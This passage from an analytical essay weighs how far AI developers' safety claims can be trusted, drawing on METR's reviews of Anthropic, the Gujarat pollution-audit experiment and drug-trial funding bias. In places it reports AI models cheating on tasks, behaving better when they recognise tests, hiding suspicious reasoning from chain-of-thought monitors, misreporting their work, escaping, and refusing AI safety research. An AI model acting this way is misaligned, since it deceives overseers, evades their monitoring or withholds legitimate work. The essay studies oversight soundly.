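A fairly small reward could therefore have been enough for a careless developer to copy the restrictions on Astra or a two-week pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks more expensive, but OpenAI already had the previous Astra to sell. If an older model is worth more than 6, even a careless developer would rather keep selling it than replace it with the dangerous one. The new model would also have annoyed customers by misreporting what it had done.

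The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and within about ten weeks OpenAI had paused training twice, restricted Astra and shelved its successor. If publicity temporarily raises the careless developer's harm share from 0.04 to above the 0.30 cutoff, the developer holds the dangerous model back even though its values haven't changed.

Public pressure can greatly reduce how much outsiders learn from a developer's decision to hold back a model. Suppose they think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful one always holds back a dangerous model. If a careless one holds back a dangerous model only one time in ten, seeing the developer hold one back raises their confidence that it is careful from 50 to 91 per cent. If public pressure makes careless developers hold back nine times in ten, their confidence rises only to 53 per cent.

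The public is still safer when a company holds back a model under pressure, so these cases support the view that exposure and legal threats can restrain developers. But they give little reason to expect the same restraint once attention fades.

OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical is probably better evidence of good faith than its decisions about release. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026), and few outsiders could have objected if OpenAI had quietly classified it as High instead. Companies have a strong reason to make such judgments in their own favour. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, is quoted by Gallagher explaining that the company dropped its pledge to pause because it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made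 unreasonable judgments as a result. OpenAI's framework creates similar pressure, but the company still gave Astra the classification that was worse for its business.

The Critical label can justify restrictions, but it can also serve as advertising. It shows companies that defend computer networks that Astra is extremely good at finding flaws. OpenAI has since opened a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to customers of its Daybreak Red programme, after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, as The Vanguard USA reported.

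The most convincing evidence of good faith would be a company holding back a model that customers wanted, because it endangered other people, when the company was under no outside pressure. No public case clearly meets all these conditions. Customers wanted Astra, and much of the danger was to others, but OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that summer and released the model with restrictions.

### Decisions that outsiders never see

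A developer that holds back a model without outside pressure may never mention it. Its staff may retrain the model until it passes, and perhaps nobody will ever say the company held back the first version. A developer is even less likely to announce that a model barely passed, or that leadership overruled a worried tester and nothing went wrong.

The July attack revealed one such model to the public, which might otherwise never have learned that it existed. Fortune reports that the unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that the company has since deactivated it.

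Even serious incidents can take a long time to become public. AI companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour openness even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. This should help with escapes but not with disputed release decisions, which involve no escape to report.

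These gaps make it impossible to calculate how often developers hold back. Suppose developers made twenty decisions about worrying models, and the public knows of only six, four to hold and two to release. The share held back could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if developers released all fourteen of the other models, to 90 per cent, if they held them all back. More press coverage of the six known cases would not narrow that range.

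### A record that could settle the question

To settle the question, somebody outside the company would need a full record of its decisions, including the ones that caused no trouble. For each model, the record would have to contain:

- the danger thresholds, with the date of every change to them
- every test result, including trial runs and results just below a threshold
- any objections from staff, even vague ones
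- the planned launch date and the revenue that the company expected
- the recommendation to leadership, the final decision, and who made it

An investigator could then check whether money affected the decisions. Suppose a developer had 20 models with similarly worrying test results. If it held back eight of the ten it expected to earn little, but only two of the ten it expected to earn a lot, safety alone would be a poor explanation for the difference.

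Scores close to a limit would also be useful evidence. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent against a limit of 50, after releasing the coding model that exceeded the company's limit on lying. A single score like this proves nothing. But if scores within a few points of a limit are equally likely to fall on either side, at least nine out of ten such scores would pass only about 1 per cent of the time. A record with many such clusters of passing scores would therefore be suspicious.

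A cluster could still have an innocent cause, because a developer is supposed to keep working on a model until it meets the standard. Finding the cause would therefore require a record of what changed between runs. If the developer retrained the model to be more honest, the limit worked as intended. If it only rewrote the questions or changed the grader, the model may be as dishonest as before.

A single company releases too few major models for reliable statistics, but investigators could include smaller decisions, such as whether to let employees start using a model. They could also combine records from different companies if the companies measured the same things in the same way.

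Much of this record would be too sensitive to publish, but a regulator or an embedded evaluator could examine it confidentially. California's lawsuit may reveal some of it sooner, since a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. The state says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The record would have to include informal doubts because test results alone can be misleading. A file with only the scores for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have shown that the model did well in its tests and that users liked it. An investigator would have learned that something was wrong only from testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

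## Do outside checks change what is found and reported?

Even a complete record of a developer's decisions would contain only what its staff had looked for and written down. Supporters of embedded evaluators think an independent outsider would find more, or at least report it differently. People who trust disclosure and market pressure expect a smaller difference, because they think developers already have good reasons to report honestly. Supporters of an outside decision-maker doubt that a more accurate report would change what the developer does.

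The best causal evidence comes from factories in India. Drug trials provide much more data, but it's harder to interpret. The evidence from AI consists of a handful of cases.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

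With the regulator's help, the researchers tested a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
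- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that were just within the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it.

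| System | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

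Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new one. The reform therefore changed what individual auditors reported, and didn't just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The auditors under the old system were outsiders too. They had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. These safeguards resemble the fixed terms and licences that people have proposed for AI evaluators. They didn't prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat, because plants still chose and paid their auditors.

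The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

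They attribute the pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. Better audits reduced pollution because the regulator was able and willing to punish the violations that auditors found.

The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonuses mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began. The parts probably also depend on each other. Rechecks help less if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment helps less if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. An AI developer that adopted only one part shouldn't expect an 80 per cent improvement.

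### Who pays for drug trials

In Gujarat, auditors made up numbers. Medical research suggests that results can favour whoever pays for them even when the work looks sound.

In 2012 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled 48 studies of how industry funding relates to trial results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that it found industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome. If 60 out of 100 independent trials were positive, about 79 out of 100 industry-funded ones would be. The industry-funded studies were also less likely to find harms, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes. A 2017 update drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical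 Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Ordinary measures of study quality don't explain the difference, since the 2012 review found about the same risk of bias in both groups. It also found that industry-funded researchers drew conclusions their data didn't justify, which is one possible explanation. Another is that the sponsor chooses the research question. A quality checklist can show whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, but it may not show that the sponsor compared its drug with a weak alternative. An AI developer could likewise choose an easy test and run it correctly.

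Nobody assigned funding at random, so some of the difference may arise because companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, rather than from bias. The pattern also varies between fields. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found an association with industry funding. The six that didn't included the only two that searched for trials systematically.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. They favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of trials where outsiders could read the full protocol, the plan for what to measure and how, and in 84 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence against the view that published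 commitments are enough, although making a protocol available isn't the same as registering it before the trial starts.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about AI comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk in question was low. It also found errors and weak arguments that Anthropic had missed.

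The first is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised in training for writing down suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic at first replied that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

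An outsider's question clearly led the developer to find something it had missed here. But METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up computing power between models. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. As the two sides revised their documents, METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor.

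METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR found fairly mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For instance, the model cheated on METR's own tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, although METR's methods for detecting cheating weren't identical for the two models. METR also worried that the model could recognise tests and behave better in them.

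Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse than reported at carrying out secret side tasks. The error had made the model look more dangerous, so commercial interest doesn't explain it. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

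#### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's May 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found several problems with this evidence:

- Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic then followed up with those five, who it said had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds on reflection.
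- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no".
- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent.
- The survey's title and wording told employees that Anthropic wanted to rule the ability out.

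METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even if the conversations were fair, a company that rechecks only the worrying answers corrects false alarms and leaves false reassurances in place. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by randomly choosing which readings to repeat.

METR could have learned about the five original answers from Anthropic's public system card. It learned about the miscounted one only because Anthropic told it privately, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. So private access exposed an error in a claim that favoured the company, and outside readers couldn't have found that error.

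METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of what had happened since the release. METR (2026) wrote in its summary of the review that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But by May, people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating research, and METR had run its own tests. A reviewer judging the same report before release would have had much less reason to agree with it.

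#### Deeper access and more redactions

In November, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

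The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR's figure included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released ones could still argue that progress had hardly accelerated.

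METR thus told the public something it couldn't have worked out for itself. It's less clear that METR told Anthropic much it didn't know. METR's estimate is an independent interpretation of Anthropic's own benchmark scores, and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat. METR seems to have narrowed the gap between what the company knows and what everyone else knows, but only partly, because the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

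Anthropic had more control over some of the earlier reviews, but apparently made little use of it. It could have vetoed the March and May reviews, as well as an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May and October reviews, and METR reworded one minor point in the March review to protect confidential information. During the March and May reviews, METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing Anthropic's work, so people would probably have noticed if either review had never appeared.

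None of these reviews is known to have changed a release decision. Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 were already on sale when METR published its verdicts on them. METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low, so the reviews don't show what the company would do if an evaluator told it before a launch that the risk was high.

### Government testers and competitors

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. It often has to work quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

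A short test can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and testers can make 1,000 attempts a week, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour within a week and a 98 per cent chance within four weeks. If the institute finds nothing new in a few days, that is only weak evidence that the developer found everything.

In at least one case, the institute saw more of a problem than the developer had. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research. In a passage that METR quotes, Anthropic said these refusals hadn't been a significant obstacle in its own work but had been especially common in the institute's tests. Anthropic may have seen fewer refusals because its staff set the models different tasks. It later reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR at first questioned the evidence, then withdrew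 its objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause of the improvement. There is no sign that the refusals affected a release.

In the summer of 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of whether models invent facts.

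Each company could apply tests that the other hadn't designed, which is useful if developers tend to choose tests that suit their own models. But the results don't show that either company had concealed anything. The models were already public, so the exercise came too late to affect their release.

The incentives in such an exchange are also mixed. A company gains from finding faults in a competitor's model, so its criticism deserves some caution and its praise is more credible. But each company knows that the other will soon publish a report on its models, which may encourage both to be gentle.

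### How far pollution and medicine resemble AI

The finding from Gujarat most likely to carry over to AI is that the same auditors report differently when their incentives change. Auditors there cared about fees and repeat business, and AI evaluators presumably do too. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Auditors in Gujarat were falsifying nearly three in ten readings, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic describe a miscount, overconfident arguments and badly designed questions, but no invented results. If AI developers are more honest than those auditors were, the same reform would have less to correct.

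It would also be harder to tell whether the reform had worked for AI evaluations. In the pollution audits, an engineering college could visit the same chimney ten days later, use the same equipment and compare the reading with a fixed limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a gap between its reading and the auditor's was good evidence of false reporting. With an AI model, a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's could just reflect different methods. Two honest teams can get very different results from the same model because one gives it better tools or more attempts, and a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

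Medicine is probably the closer comparison. Drug companies and AI developers both choose what to test and how to describe the results, so a favourable report from either can mislead without containing a false number. But drug trials usually measure something that matters in itself, such as whether patients survive. AI safety tests usually measure a substitute, such as answers to questions about biology, so their results are even more open to interpretation.

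There are also too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment by randomising whole companies. Suppose researchers randomly assigned independent evaluators to three developers out of six, and all three then reported more problems than any of the others. If the evaluators made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20. Researchers could learn more by randomly choosing which tests to check within each company. For example, an outsider could repeat a random fifth of a developer's safety tests without saying in advance which ones.

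The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator was ready to cut off their water and electricity. METR can publish objections but can't impose penalties. The reduction in false reports is therefore a better guide than the reduction in pollution to what AI evaluators might achieve.

### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out how much outside checks add, a developer and an outside evaluator would have to test the same version of a model over the same weeks with the same tools. They would agree beforehand on which danger to test for and what level of it would cross the threshold. Each would record its final findings before seeing the other's, and both would then publish them, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

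Each team should run the other's test as well as its own. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the testers or the tests. The figures below are invented and show the share of dangerous tasks a model completes.

| Who runs the test | Developer's test | Outsider's test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | 45% |
| Outsider | 25% | 50% |

If each team ran only its own test, the results would be 20 and 50 per cent, and readers might suspect the developer of careless or dishonest work. The full table shows that changing the testers changes the result by only five points, while changing the test changes it by 25. The remedy would then be to let someone else choose the test, since paying independent testers to rerun the developer's test would achieve little. If most of the difference came from the testers, the Gujarat reforms would be more useful.

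Comparing two independent lists of problems can also show roughly how many both teams missed. Suppose the developer finds 12 problems, the outsider finds ten, and six are on both lists. The outsider found half of the problems on the developer's list. If it also found half of all the problems, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to find, as subtle misbehaviour by a model may well be.

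Researchers can check for such shared blind spots by training a model to misbehave in a known way and seeing whether each team notices. Anthropic has run trials like this. In its 2025 review, METR called the method promising but wasn't surprised that auditors caught the planted behaviour, because it was broad, common and easy to trigger. In a harder trial, the planted behaviour would be rare, and some models would have nothing wrong with them, so that neither team could do well by flagging every model.

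The comparison should also cover the release decision. Before seeing the outsider's results, the developer's leaders would record their intended decision under seal, then later publish it beside their final one. If the outsider often found more dangers but the final decision always matched the sealed one, outside checks would be improving the reports without making releases safer.
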